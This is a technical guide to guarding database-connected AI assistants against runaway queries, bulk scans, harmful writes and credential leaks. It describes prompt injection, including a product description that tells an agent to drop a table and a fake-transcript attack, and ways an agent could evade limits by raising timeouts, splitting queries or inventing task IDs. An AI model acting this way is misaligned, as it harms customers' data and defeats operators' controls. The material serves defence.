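# Guarding database-connected AI assistants against runaway queries, bulk scans and credential leakage

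## How an AI assistant queries a database, and what can go wrong

An AI assistant connected to a database is a language model that can run queries on live data and act on the results. Developers build these assistants into dashboards, support chats and internal reporting tools so that people can ask for figures in ordinary language instead of writing a query or waiting for an analyst. The practice is now common. At Honeycomb, whose customers query monitoring data from their own software, agents make nearly 20% of interactive queries each month. The company reported this figure in the July release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting assistants to outside systems.

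Permissions, time limits and spending caps are much older than these assistants. Engineers designed them for people, who type slowly, and for programs whose queries a developer wrote and tested beforehand. An assistant writes new queries as it goes, can send hundreds in an hour, and may write quite different ones if the text it reads changes.

### From question to answer

Most business data is stored in tables, with named columns (order number, date, amount) and one row for each order, customer or payment. SQL is the standard language for working with these tables. A SELECT statement reads rows; INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE add, change and remove them; DROP TABLE removes a whole table. A WHERE clause specifies which rows the statement applies to.

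Suppose a shop manager types "What did we sell yesterday?" *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of answering into three steps. First, the software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the available tables and columns, and the manager's question, and the model responds with SQL. Second, the software runs that SQL on the database. Third, it appends the returned rows to the same prompt, which makes them part of the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. The model then writes a sentence giving the day's total.

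An agent can repeat this cycle many times for one request, running a query, reading the result and running another to check it. Its queries pass through a connector, the program that sends them to the database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

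MCP separates the application that a person uses, called the host, from the connectors, called servers. The host requests a list of tools from each server, which returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of execute_sql, whose inputs are a region and the text of a query. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the host's client program sends the call, and the result goes into the model's context. No person has to trigger the call. The specification recommends, but does not require, that someone always be able to refuse it.

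The connector works with little information. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, so a connector that receives a query for every customer's address cannot check whether anyone asked for it. The current version of the protocol also has no sessions, so unless the developer adds a way to link calls, the connector cannot tell the hundredth query of a task from the first. When a call fails, the host should pass the error to the model so that it can correct the query and try again. This is useful, but it can also start a loop.

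### Accounts, transactions and bills

Every query runs under a database account. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, calls these accounts roles. PostgreSQL's *Database Roles* explains that a role can stand for one user or a group. Each role holds privileges, such as SELECT on one table or UPDATE on another. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* states that when someone creates a table, only its owner (normally the role that created it) and superusers can use it until one of them grants privileges to others. The database checks the privileges of the role that logged in. If a connector uses the same role for everyone, a trainee's question and a finance director's question run with the same privileges.

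A transaction groups several statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. The user opens it with BEGIN and ends it with COMMIT, which makes the changes permanent, or ROLLBACK, which cancels them. According to PostgreSQL's *Transactions*, PostgreSQL treats each statement sent without a BEGIN as its own transaction and commits it if it succeeds. A mistaken DELETE sent on its own therefore cannot be rolled back once it finishes, and recovery depends on backups.

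Large companies often keep their analytical data in a cloud warehouse, a database that a provider runs and rents out, such as Google's BigQuery. Under BigQuery's default plan, described in Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing*, customers pay for bytes scanned, the amount of stored data each query reads, regardless of how much it returns. Adding LIMIT 10 cuts the output to ten rows but does not by itself lower the charge.

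### An example: the shop's assistant

In an invented online shop, staff ask an assistant for reports, and customers use the same assistant in a support chat to ask about their orders. Outside merchants also sell through the shop and write their own product descriptions.

The shop's warehouse bills by bytes scanned, as BigQuery does, and controls access through roles, as PostgreSQL does. Its orders table covers one year and takes up 1.2 tebibytes (TiB), where 1 TiB is 1,024 GiB, or about 1.1 trillion bytes. The table is split by day, so each day takes up roughly 3.4 GiB. The customers table has one million rows of names, addresses and telephone numbers, but at 500 bytes a row it takes up only half a gigabyte.

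The connector logs in with a shared password. The developer who set it up used the account that had created the tables, because that account already worked, then gave its password to two colleagues and a nightly reporting script.

CostBench's *All Google BigQuery Plans & Pricing* lists BigQuery's price as $6.25 per TiB, with the first TiB each month free. At that price, a query that reads every column costs the shop about two cents for one day's orders and $7.50 for the whole table.

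### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. In a direct attack, the attacker types the text into the chat. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants it where the assistant will read it later, such as in a product description or a delivery note. Pedro and colleagues call the attack P2SQL injection when it results in a harmful database query.

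The weakness arises because language models receive instructions, questions and retrieved rows as one run of text, from which they predict what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can steer it into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) contrasts this with SQL injection, the older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command. SQL has a fixed grammar, so a program can mark exactly where a value begins and ends, which isn't possible in ordinary language. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's view that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

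### Four failures

A runaway query uses far more time, computing or money than the task needs, and it can look correct. Suppose the manager asks for sales in March. If the query gives a start and an end date, the warehouse reads 31 days of orders, about 104 GiB, which costs about 64 cents. If the query extracts the month from each date and compares it with 3, BigQuery cannot determine in advance which days to skip, so it reads the whole table, as Google Cloud's *Query partitioned tables* documents. The second query returns the same figure but costs twelve times as much.

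Running queries in a loop multiplies the cost. BigQuery charges nothing for queries that fail or that it can answer from its cache, so a loop becomes expensive when each query succeeds and differs slightly from the last but does not settle the question. One full scan a minute for twelve hours would cost the shop $5,400. Other runaway queries read little data but require a lot of computation. If the assistant joins the customers table to itself without a matching condition, the database reads only half a gigabyte of stored data but has to work through a trillion pairs of rows. An attacker could cause either problem with a delivery note telling the assistant to compare every order with every other order before it replies.

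A bulk scan reads most or all of a table. The March query is one example, but the term also covers reads that cost little and do harm by exposing data. If asked whether any customers have duplicate accounts, the assistant could have the database count them and return a single number, or it could fetch all million rows and look through them itself. The rows would then be in the model's context, probably in the conversation log, and with the model's provider if the shop does not run its own model. At the price above, copying every customer's row costs about a third of a cent, too little to notice on the bill. A customer can also cause a bulk scan deliberately, by persuading the assistant in the support chat to show other people's orders. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* uses nearly this case, a chat agent allowed to read a whole orders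 table, as its example of an unsafe design.

Harmful writes change or destroy data that should have stayed as it was. For example, a customer asks for a new delivery address, and the assistant writes an UPDATE without its WHERE clause, which gives one million customers the same address. Other errors are harder to spot. Summers and colleagues describe agents that move a record into a state that the business rules forbid, even after being told not to. In the shop, an agent might mark an order "refunded" before anyone has returned the goods. They also give an example of prompt injection, in which a merchant's description of a matcha tea contains an instruction to drop the users table. An agent that was only supposed to summarise the products reads the description and drops the table.

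The remaining failure is a leaked credential, here the shared password. It may be in a settings file that the assistant can open, or in an error message that includes the full connection details. While trying to fix a failed login, the assistant might print the password in the chat or copy it into a script. An attacker can also request it through injected text. Whoever obtains the password can log in without the assistant, bypassing the rules in the prompt and the checks in the connector. The shop would also struggle to respond, because the assistant, the two colleagues and the nightly script all appear in its logs as one account, and changing the password cuts all of them off at once.

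### Five places for a control

The shop can put a control in the prompt, the connector, a gateway, the database or the cloud account. The control's location determines what can get past it.

| Place | What it is | A control the shop could put there | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model's standing instructions | "Never change data" | A model error or injected text |
| Connector | The program that sends queries to the database | A maximum number of rows per answer | Anyone who logs in directly with the password |
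| Gateway | A service between connectors and databases | Refusal of order queries without a date range | Logins by another route, or SQL that the gateway misreads |
| Database | The engine that stores the data and runs the queries | A role without the right to update or delete | Anything the role's privileges allow |
| Cloud account | The provider's account, with its identities, billing and backups | A daily spending limit | Damage that costs little |

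The Model Context Protocol specification requires connectors to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but how well they do so depends on whoever writes each connector. Some companies place a gateway between the assistant and the connector. Since July 2026 the protocol has put the tool's name in a header of each web request, so the gateway can refuse a call without reading the message body. The name gives little information about the query, though, because execute_sql can run either a harmless count or a DROP TABLE.

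Google Cloud recommends giving each agent a separate cloud identity with only the permissions it needs, and using the database's own permissions as a second layer. An attacker who steals the agent's access token is then still restricted by the database's permissions.

A rule in the prompt enters the model as more text and makes some outputs more likely and others less so, but nothing checks the finished query against the rule before the query runs. Pedro and colleagues show how an attacker can try to defeat such a rule by writing a fake transcript in which the assistant has already dropped the table and reported success, then repeating the demand as a new question. Models tend to continue a text consistently, so the next output may be the real command. Prompt rules are still worth writing, since they take little effort and can prevent some ordinary mistakes. But Google Cloud advises that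 telling an agent to enforce access rules is typically not enough to protect the data. Summers and colleagues argue more generally that better models and prompts are unlikely ever to be perfect, and that asking a person to approve every action wears the approvers out. They want the database and other systems to enforce the rules.

Database permissions, by contrast, do not depend on the conversation. When the connector sends an UPDATE, PostgreSQL checks whether the connector's role has that privilege on that table, and returns an error if it does not. Nothing written in the conversation can change the result, so the model gets the same error whether it made a mistake or an attacker fully controls it.

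This protection depends on the role, and the shop chose a bad one, because its connector logs in as the owner of the tables. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, an owner holds every privilege by default, and the only way to remove an owner's right to drop a table is to change who owns it. The PostgreSQL manual says that row-level security, a database rule that decides which rows each user can see, typically does not apply to the owner either. The database would therefore check every statement from the shop's assistant but allow nearly all of them.

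A narrower role would prevent the harmful writes and, with row-level security, stop one customer from seeing another's orders. It would do little to reduce the bill, because PostgreSQL's table privileges don't limit what a query costs. A role that is allowed to read the orders table can read all 1.2 TiB of it every time the assistant sends the query.

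## Limits on a single query

A per-query cap is a hard limit on a single query's running time, bytes read or result size. Table privileges don't set such limits. One cap is rarely enough, because these quantities vary independently. For example, a query can read a terabyte in three seconds and return a single number.

### Statement timeouts

A statement timeout cancels a query that runs for longer than a set time. PostgreSQL measures that time from when the command reaches the server until the server finishes it. The default is zero, which turns the limit off, so an unconfigured database would run the shop's self-join of a million customers until it finished. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* advises against setting a timeout for the whole server, because it would apply to every session. An administrator can set it for one role instead, as a 2024 reply on PostgreSQL's mailing list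 explains. The shop could then limit the assistant's queries to 30 seconds while still allowing the nightly script's queries an hour, but only if it first gives the two separate accounts.

The role's timeout is a default that the session can change. Crunchy Data's *Control Runaway Postgres Queries With Statement Timeout* shows a SET command that raises it to 30 minutes for the occasional long job. An assistant that writes its own SQL can send the same command, and a timeout error may prompt it to. The connector therefore has to either refuse such commands, including the set_config function, which can change the timeout from inside a SELECT, or enforce its own time limit.

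Statement timeouts leave two further gaps. According to postgresqlco.nf, PostgreSQL has timed each statement in a message separately since version 13, so ten statements sent together can run for ten times the limit. The timeout also excludes the time between statements. If an agent opens a transaction, updates an order and then spends a minute generating its next step, it can keep that order's row locked and delay the checkout without exceeding any statement timeout. PostgreSQL has separate settings to end sessions left idle inside a transaction and to limit how long a statement waits for a lock, but both are off by default.

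Cloud providers set very long default time limits on queries. Snowflake's *Parameters* lists a default of two days per statement and a maximum of seven. Snowflake runs queries on groups of rented servers, which it calls virtual warehouses, and an administrator can set a timeout on the warehouse as well as on the session. The lower of the two applies, so an assistant cannot raise the administrator's limit from inside its session. Databricks, another cloud data platform, also has a two-day default, but its *statement timeout* ranks the session setting first, so a value set there overrides the administrator's.

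A timeout can also stop harmless queries. In Amazon Redshift, the statement timeout includes time spent waiting in a queue, according to AWS's *statement_timeout*, so a two-second query can fail before it starts. Redshift's other time limits count only execution time.

If the connector enforces its own time limit, it has to cancel the query when time runs out, because dropping the connection may not stop the query. By default, Snowflake lets queries in progress finish when a connection breaks abruptly, and the customer pays for the servers while they run.

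Where the price depends on running time, a timeout limits spending directly. SELECT's *How to use Query Timeouts in Snowflake* puts the cost of one two-day query on an extra-large warehouse at nearly $2,000. At that rate, a one-minute limit would cap the cost at about 70 cents.

### Running time and cost

BigQuery's default plan charges for bytes scanned, so a timeout limits spending there only if the slow queries are also the expensive ones. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay (2025) tested this in *Cost Trade-offs of Reasoning and Non-Reasoning Large Language Models*. They gave six models from late 2025 the same 30 questions about a 230 GB public copy of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and ran each of the 180 queries once on BigQuery with caching off. Ten questions needed a single table, ten needed two or three joins, and ten needed subqueries or larger joins. The prompt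 described the tables and columns but gave no advice about cost.

Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

| Model | Mean read per query (MB) | Median (MB) | Mean time (s) | Queries over 5 GB (of 30) | Date filters missing (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 1,789 | 1,370 | 3.09 | 1 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2,039 | 1,625 | 4.36 | 1 | 3 |
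| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 2,191 | 1,270 | 2.65 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reasoning) | 2,440 | 1,300 | 2.82 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,496 | 1,190 | 3.20 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6,037 | 1,365 | 4.27 | 4 | 3 |

Only one of the 180 answers was wrong, a GPT-5.1 query that lacked an aggregation clause. Costs varied far more than correctness. The highest mean cost was 3.4 times the lowest, but the medians were close, so a few very large queries account for most of the difference. The largest, GPT-5.1's query for questions asked by users with a reputation above 100,000, read 36,640 MB, a fifth of that model's total in the study. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay found inefficient joins and unnecessary columns in the outliers. One GPT-5.1 query joined questions to users and selected every column, including the full text of each post.

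The correlation between bytes read and running time was 0.16, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Running time therefore explains only 2.6% (0.16 squared) of the variation in bytes read. BigQuery can finish a large scan as quickly as a small one by spreading it over many machines, while a query that reads little data may need a lot of computation.

The study's 300-second timeout could not have stopped any query. No model averaged more than 4.36 seconds over its 30 queries, so each model's queries took at most 131 seconds in total. A 30-second timeout could have stopped at most four queries per model, and not necessarily the expensive ones, because run time correlates so weakly with cost. A company on BigQuery's default plan should therefore not count on a timeout to control its bill.

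Timeouts still help against heavy computation. Sonnet 4.5 answered one question with a four-table join that used 46,620 slot-seconds (a slot is BigQuery's unit of computing capacity), while its other 29 queries averaged 72 slot-seconds. The extra computation adds nothing to a bill based on bytes, but if a company rents a fixed number of slots, it leaves less capacity for other queries.

Eighteen of the questions called for a date filter, like the start and end dates in the shop's March query. The six models left it out of 26 of the 108 resulting queries. BigQuery can't add the filter afterwards, because nothing in the SQL indicates which dates the user meant. The number of missing filters did not predict which model's queries cost the most. Gemini 3 Pro left out nine and GPT-5.1 only three, yet GPT-5.1 read more than twice as much data per query. A connector that checked only for date filters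 would let through queries that read too many columns.

Deochake and Mukhopadhyay also recommend reasoning models, whose queries read 44.5% fewer bytes on average than those of the other models. The gap was widest on the hardest questions, at 2,600 MB against 5,580 MB. It is less clear that reasoning caused the gap. The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning models were also their makers' flagships, and Sonnet 4.5, which was not in the reasoning group, read less than two of the three models that were. As indirect evidence, they cite better date filtering: the reasoning models included date filters in 89% of applicable queries, against 67% for the rest. But their counts for individual models give 13 omissions out of 54 in each group. A lower average also does not limit what a single query can read, and even Opus 4.5 wrote one that read more than 5 GB.

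### Planner estimates

A database can estimate how much work a query will take before running it. PostgreSQL's planner compares several ways to carry out each query and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Putting EXPLAIN in front of a query returns this estimate without running the query, so a connector can check it first and reject any query above a threshold.

PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* gives the estimated cost of a full read of a table with 345 disk pages and 10,000 rows. At 1 unit per page and 0.01 per row, the total is 345 + 100 = 445 units. If the shop kept its customers table in PostgreSQL, with the usual 8 KB pages, the table would fill about 61,000 pages, and a full read would come to about 71,000 units. The trillion pairs of rows in the self-join, at 0.01 units each, would come to at least 10 billion, roughly 140,000 times as much. Any cost threshold between the two would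 stop the join before it starts, whereas a timeout would let it load the server for the full 30 seconds on every attempt.

The planner's estimates are in arbitrary units, so a threshold has to come from experience with each database. Because the planner works from random samples of the data, its row counts are approximate and can change from day to day. It also leaves out the time needed to send results to the client, so fetching all million customers gets about the same estimate as counting them.

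For bulk scans, a connector can multiply two other numbers in the same output, the expected number of rows and their average width in bytes. The product is the estimated size of the result, about 500 MB for the full customer list and a few bytes for the count.

### Dry runs and byte caps

BigQuery's equivalent of EXPLAIN is the dry run, which checks a query and returns the number of bytes it would process. Under the default plan, that number converts directly into a price. BigQuery can also enforce a limit through a setting called maximum bytes billed, described in Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*. BigQuery estimates the bytes before running the query, and if the estimate is over the limit, the query fails without a charge. The connector sends this limit alongside the SQL, so nothing the assistant writes in the query can change it, but someone who logs in directly with the shop's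 shared password can leave it out.

Suppose the shop caps each query at 20 GiB, or about 12 cents. A report on one day's orders, at 2 cents, passes. A five-day report also passes, at about 17 GiB, but a six-day report goes just over the cap. The careless March query, which would have cost $7.50, fails and costs nothing. The well-written March query also fails, because it needs 104 GiB.

The cap is less restrictive for queries that name only the columns they need, because BigQuery stores each column separately and charges only for those it reads. If the date and amount columns make up 5% of the orders table, a query that uses only those columns to calculate the March total reads about 5 GiB. The same query for the whole year reads 61 GiB and still fails.

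Some queries are refused because the estimate is too high. Say a customer asks in the support chat about an old order but doesn't give a date, so the query has to cover the whole year. The shop can cluster the table by customer number, which stores each customer's rows close together and lets BigQuery skip most of the rest. But for clustered tables the estimate is only an upper bound, so BigQuery might refuse a query that would read only a few megabytes because the estimate exceeds 20 GiB.

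At the other extreme, BigQuery bills at least 10 MiB for every query, so a cap below that level blocks everything.

A byte cap does not stop the self-join of the customers table or an assistant that copies out the whole table, because both read too few bytes to reach the cap.

### Why LIMIT does not lower the bill

On an ordinary table, BigQuery charges for all the bytes in the columns and partitions that a query refers to, however few rows it returns. Selecting every column of the orders table with LIMIT 10 therefore costs the shop $7.50. Clustered tables are an exception, because BigQuery can stop scanning once it has read enough blocks to fill the result.

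PostgreSQL can often stop early. In one example in its manual, adding LIMIT 2 to a search that should match ten rows lowers the estimated cost from 70.27 units to 14.28, because the query is expected to stop a fifth of the way through. The same SQL query can therefore take little work on PostgreSQL but be expensive on BigQuery.

The difference matters for agents because they often look at a few sample rows to learn what a table contains. The open-source assistant in *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) does this for every table before it writes its first query. It runs on PostgreSQL, where reading a few rows takes little work. BigQuery has a separate preview function that returns rows for free, which a connector can offer to the assistant as its own tool.

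### A 5 GB cap on recorded queries

In Deochake and Mukhopadhyay's study, ten of the 180 queries read more than 5 GB, so a byte cap at that level would have stopped 5.6% of the total. Only one answer in the study was wrong, so at least nine of those ten queries were correct.

Whether these count as false blocks depends on what the cap is for. It would have been nearly useless as a check on correctness but better as a limit on cost. The 180 queries read about 540 GB in total, and the ten largest account for at least 82 GB (15%) of that. Their true share is probably higher, since this figure counts nine of them at the minimum of 5 GB.

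It also matters whether the model could have answered the question by scanning less data. GPT-5.1's 36.6 GB query probably scanned more than it needed to, since Deochake and Mukhopadhyay blame such outliers largely on unnecessary columns and poor joins. But each of the four most economical models also went over 5 GB exactly once. They may all have done so on the same question, one that no query could answer by scanning less. The published totals don't show whether this happened, and nobody reran the blocked queries to check.

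At the study's price of $6.25 per terabyte, all 180 queries together cost only about $3.40. On a larger database, the total would be higher because many more bytes would be billed at the same rate.

### Row and token limits

Row caps and token limits restrict the size of a query's result. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, about four characters of English. These limits do little to lower the bill, because the database has usually run the query before they apply, but they reduce how much data reaches the model, the conversation log and the model's provider.

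Ijaz's assistant returns at most 50 rows to the user by default. When the model has to repair a query that failed or came back empty, it receives at most three rows of the result. Snowflake also has a row limit, but it applies only to connections through the SQL API and sets no maximum by default.

A row cap is easy to get around, even by accident, because SQL can join a million addresses into one text value that counts as a single row. A token limit catches this. Neo4j's connector for its graph database cuts off each result at a token limit, which is 8,000 in the company's example configuration. At 500 bytes a row, that would be about 64 of the shop's customers. The connector also stops queries after 30 seconds by default and drops lists of 128 items or more, which are mostly long series of numbers that help with searching but are useless to the model as text. One reason Neo4j gives for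 limiting results is that every intermediate result passes through the model's context, and large ones make its reasoning worse.

Cutting off a result can itself cause errors. An assistant that requests the individual orders for March and receives only the first 50 may add them up and report the sum as the month's sales. The connector should include a note in the result that rows are missing, and if possible how many, so that the model can query the database for the total instead.

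An assistant can also page through a table without any single query exceeding its limit. With a cap of 50 rows, it would need 20,000 queries to copy all the shop's customer records, which would be slow and conspicuous but would cost less than $60 if each query read the whole table.

### Larger databases

Developers often set limits on a small test copy of their data, where mistakes do little harm. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026) examined what changes as the data grows. They built an agent on Spark SQL, a system for querying large datasets across many machines, and used TPC-H, a standard set of business queries whose test data can be generated at any size. When they made the data 100 times larger on the same machines, query 21, one of the harder ones, took 13.3 times as long.

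Running time therefore grew much more slowly than the amount of data. On a service that charges by bytes read, the same increase in data would make a full read about a hundred times more expensive, so a timeout would give even less warning of high costs on a large database than on a small one.

Large scans also make errors more expensive. Eizaguirre and colleagues define the expected cost per valid query as the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If 90% of attempts are valid, an answer that takes a full scan of the shop's orders costs $7.50 / 0.9 = $8.33 on average, and at 80% it costs $9.38. The difference is more than a dollar per answer, compared with about a quarter of a cent for a query on one day's orders. The formula assumes that someone notices each invalid answer and tries again. This is optimistic because a wrong filter can return a plausible number.

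Byte caps change this calculation because a refused attempt is free, but they do not help when a query fits under the cap and returns the wrong answer. To avoid the risk of endless loops and high bills, Eizaguirre and colleagues stop their agent after the first query it runs, whether or not it worked. This very strict limit also prevents the agent from correcting a simple mistake.

### Choosing the limits

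A useful cap is above the largest query that people routinely need and below the smallest one that would do harm. Past queries show where that range is, and a dry run gives the size of each query. On BigQuery, job records may be incomplete because they omit the billed bytes for any table with row-level security.

In the shop, the largest routine report reads 104 GiB and the harmful scan reads 1,229 GiB. A cap of 150 GiB allows the report, blocks the scan and limits the cost of any one query to about 92 cents. A quarterly report on all columns would need about 310 GiB, so a person would have to approve it or run it from another account. The support chat needs much less data than the managers do, so it could have a much lower cap if it had a separate account and connector.

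The table applies three limits to four of the shop's queries.

| Query | 60-second timeout | 150 GiB byte cap | 50-row cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March sales, with start and end dates | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| March sales, reading the whole year | Probably passes | Refused | Passes |
| Number of pairs in the customers table joined to itself | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| Every customer's name and address | Passes | Passes | Cut to 50 rows |

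Each limit catches a different failure, and none of them blocks the ordinary report. However, fifty customers' addresses still reach the model, and preventing that requires permissions on the rows and columns themselves. Timeouts and byte caps also don't prevent harmful writes. An UPDATE that gives every customer the same address takes little time and reads little data, so the shop also needs read-only access or checks on writes.

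### What to tell the assistant after a refusal

Under the Model Context Protocol, the host should pass errors back to the model, so the wording of a refusal becomes part of the next prompt. BigQuery's message gives the current limit and the number of bytes required, but no advice on how to make the query cheaper. If the connector also lets the assistant set the limit, the easiest response is to copy the required number of bytes into the next call, so the limit should not be one of the tool's inputs.

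Ijaz measured how much detailed errors help when a query is broken. The software gave the model PostgreSQL's error code, message and hint, and allowed up to five attempts to repair the query. On 75 questions about invented databases, the share of correct answers rose by as much as 9.3 percentage points, from 48.0% to 57.3% for Llama 4 Scout. On 437 questions from BIRD, a benchmark built on large real-world databases, the best gain was 4.6 points. But on each test, two of the five models ended up less accurate, and on BIRD the repairs turned between 17 and 24 correct answers per model into wrong ones. In many of these cases, the software had treated a correct query as a failure because it returned no rows.

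That result is a warning about refusing queries for their size, although Ijaz did not test such refusals. Such queries are often correct, as at least nine of the ten in the 5 GB example were. A model that treats the refusal as an error may change the query's meaning to get it through, for instance by requesting only five days of orders and presenting the total as March's.

The message should therefore make clear that the query did not run because it was too large, and which changes would keep its meaning. For the shop it might read: "This query was not run because it would read 1,229 GiB and the limit is 150 GiB. Filter the order date by a start and an end, and select only the columns you need. If the question needs more data than this, tell the user and do not narrow the question." The last sentence is only a prompt rule, which the model may ignore, but it gives the model an alternative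 to guessing.

A persistent assistant can also get around the cap by splitting the work. Even under the stricter cap of 20 GiB, it could read the whole year of orders in 73 queries, each covering five days. BigQuery would accept them all, and the shop would still pay $7.50.

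## Budgets for a whole task, user or day

A per-query cap does not limit the total cost, because the agent chooses how many queries to send. The shop's cap of 150 GiB limits any one query to 92 cents, but a loop that sends a query of that size every minute for twelve hours still costs $659. That is far less than the $5,400 the same loop would cost with full scans, but the cap would not stop the loop from running for another twelve hours.

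A cumulative budget limits total usage for one task, one user or a whole company's day. The limit can be set in bytes, dollars, seconds, rows or model calls.

### Keeping a running balance

The connector or the gateway can keep the balance, using the same steps for every query:

1. Identify the task, user and agent that the query belongs to, and look up what each has left.
2. Estimate the query's cost, for example with a dry run.
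3. Subtract the estimate from the balance as a reservation, or refuse the query if the balance is too small.
4. Run the query.
5. Replace the reservation with the actual cost and return any difference to the balance.

A query may therefore start only if the money already spent, the money reserved and the query's estimated cost add up to no more than the budget. If the estimates are never too low and every query goes through the connector, total spending cannot exceed the budget, however many queries the agent sends.

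Suppose the shop gives each reporting task a budget of 400 GiB, or $2.44. A task that compares sales in March, April and May needs about 310 GiB, so it stays within the budget. An agent that keeps sending slightly different versions of the March query, at 104 GiB each, gets three answers for $1.91, and its fourth query is refused. If the connector also returns the remaining balance with each result, the model may be able to finish the task using the results it already has.

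On BigQuery, the connector can set the query's maximum bytes billed to the reserved amount. On Snowflake and other systems that charge by running time, it can reserve the cost of running until the timeout and give back the unused part.

### What breaks the balance

Some budgets skip the reservation and only add up costs afterwards. That works when a person runs one query at a time, but an agent can send several at once. If ten March queries arrive together and the connector checks each against the same unspent balance of 400 GiB, all ten pass and read a total of 1,044 GiB. A BigQuery project can queue up to 1,000 interactive queries, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits*. At 150 GiB each, an agent could commit the shop to $915 before the connector recorded the first cost. The connector also has to check the balance and subtract from it in a single transaction, or two queries can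 pass against the same remaining balance.

Retries can make the balance differ from the bill. If a connection drops and the connector sends the query again, the shop may pay for both copies. Cancelling the first copy may not prevent this, because Google Cloud can charge up to the full price of a cancelled query. The connector should keep the reservation until it can look up the final cost, and give each query an identifier so it can check on the original before sending another. BigQuery also retries some queries itself, up to three attempts of six hours each, which matters for a budget that counts running time.

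The connector also has to link each query to a task. The Model Context Protocol does not do this, so the host application must attach a task identifier to every call. The model should not be able to set this identifier, because it could then get a new budget by making up a new one. Helper agents need the identifier of the task that started them, so that their queries count against the same budget. A user can also get a new budget by starting another task, so the shop needs a daily limit for each user.

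A per-user limit in the warehouse wouldn't work for the shop, because the assistant, the two colleagues and the nightly script share one account and would all draw on the same allowance. A balance kept in the connector would instead miss everything the colleagues and the script did by logging in separately.

### What agents spent in Argo-Bench

The most detailed figures on agents' warehouse spending come from *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates a food delivery company in New York. The company's records are stored in BigQuery, in 235 tables with 7.5 billion rows (941 GB). *Argo-Bench* gave 14 models 210 tasks, such as forecasting courier pay, rebuilding finance dashboards and banning fraudulent accounts. Each query could scan at most 20 GiB, which costs about 12 cents. There was no separate limit on the number of queries, but a run ended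 after 500 calls to the model or four hours. The agents' standing instructions did not mention the cost of queries.

Over 9,869 runs at several levels of reasoning effort, the agents scanned 986 TiB, more than a thousand times the size of the warehouse. The scans cost $6,160 at list price, and model fees added $14,502. An average run scanned about 102 GiB, equal to five queries at the cap, at a scanning cost of 62 cents.

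The table covers each model's 210 runs at the highest effort that Tomitsuka and colleagues tried. A task counted as solved if it scored at least 95 out of 100, and as failed if it scored below 5.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Mean warehouse cost per task | Median | Warehouse share of run's total cost (%) | Warehouse spending on failed tasks (%) | Warehouse cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
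| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8 | $0.82 | $0.27 | 15 | 9 | $2.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | $0.61 | $0.13 | 18 | 15 | $2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6 | $0.68 | $0.28 | 15 | 30 | $2.39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8 | $0.60 | $0.16 | 55 | 22 | $2.43 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.6 | $0.80 | $0.18 | 49 | 42 | $4.53 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.3 | $0.83 | $0.20 | 15 | 56 | $5.79 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | $0.86 | $0.33 | 18 | 41 | $5.16 |
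| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.6 | $1.31 | $0.42 | 76 | 47 | $7.42 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 17.1 | $0.54 | $0.23 | 16 | 54 | $3.14 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 12.4 | $0.94 | $0.21 | 73 | 51 | $7.63 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 13.8 | $1.63 | $0.68 | 25 | 57 | $11.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | $0.46 | $0.09 | 18 | 59 | $4.81 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.6 | $0.65 | $0.13 | 92 | 69 | $8.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.4 | $0.25 | $0.03 | 56 | 84 | $17.55 |

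The most expensive model's mean cost was 6.5 times the cheapest model's, although every query obeyed the same cap. Every median is well below its mean because a minority of runs repeatedly sent queries close to the 20 GiB cap. The most expensive run, by Muse Spark 1.3, cost $11.36 in warehouse charges, which is about 17 times that model's median and equal to about 93 queries at the cap.

About 45% of the warehouse spending in the table went to failed tasks. A budget could not have saved all of that money, because nobody knows at the start whether a task will fail, and many failed runs were probably cheap. Low spending also doesn't indicate a good agent, since Claude Haiku 4.5 spent the least per task but solved only three tasks.

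A company should also count warehouse charges as well as model fees. GPT-6 Luna's fees averaged six cents a task, but the total cost with the warehouse included was about 70 cents, so a limit on model spending alone would have covered less than a tenth of it.

These results come from a benchmark with simulated data, and Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each task only once per model and effort level. They did not test a cumulative budget on bytes or dollars. A limit of $3 a task would have cut $8.36 from the most expensive run, but the averages don't show how many other runs it would have stopped, or how many of those succeeded.

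### Budgets on rows, records and turns

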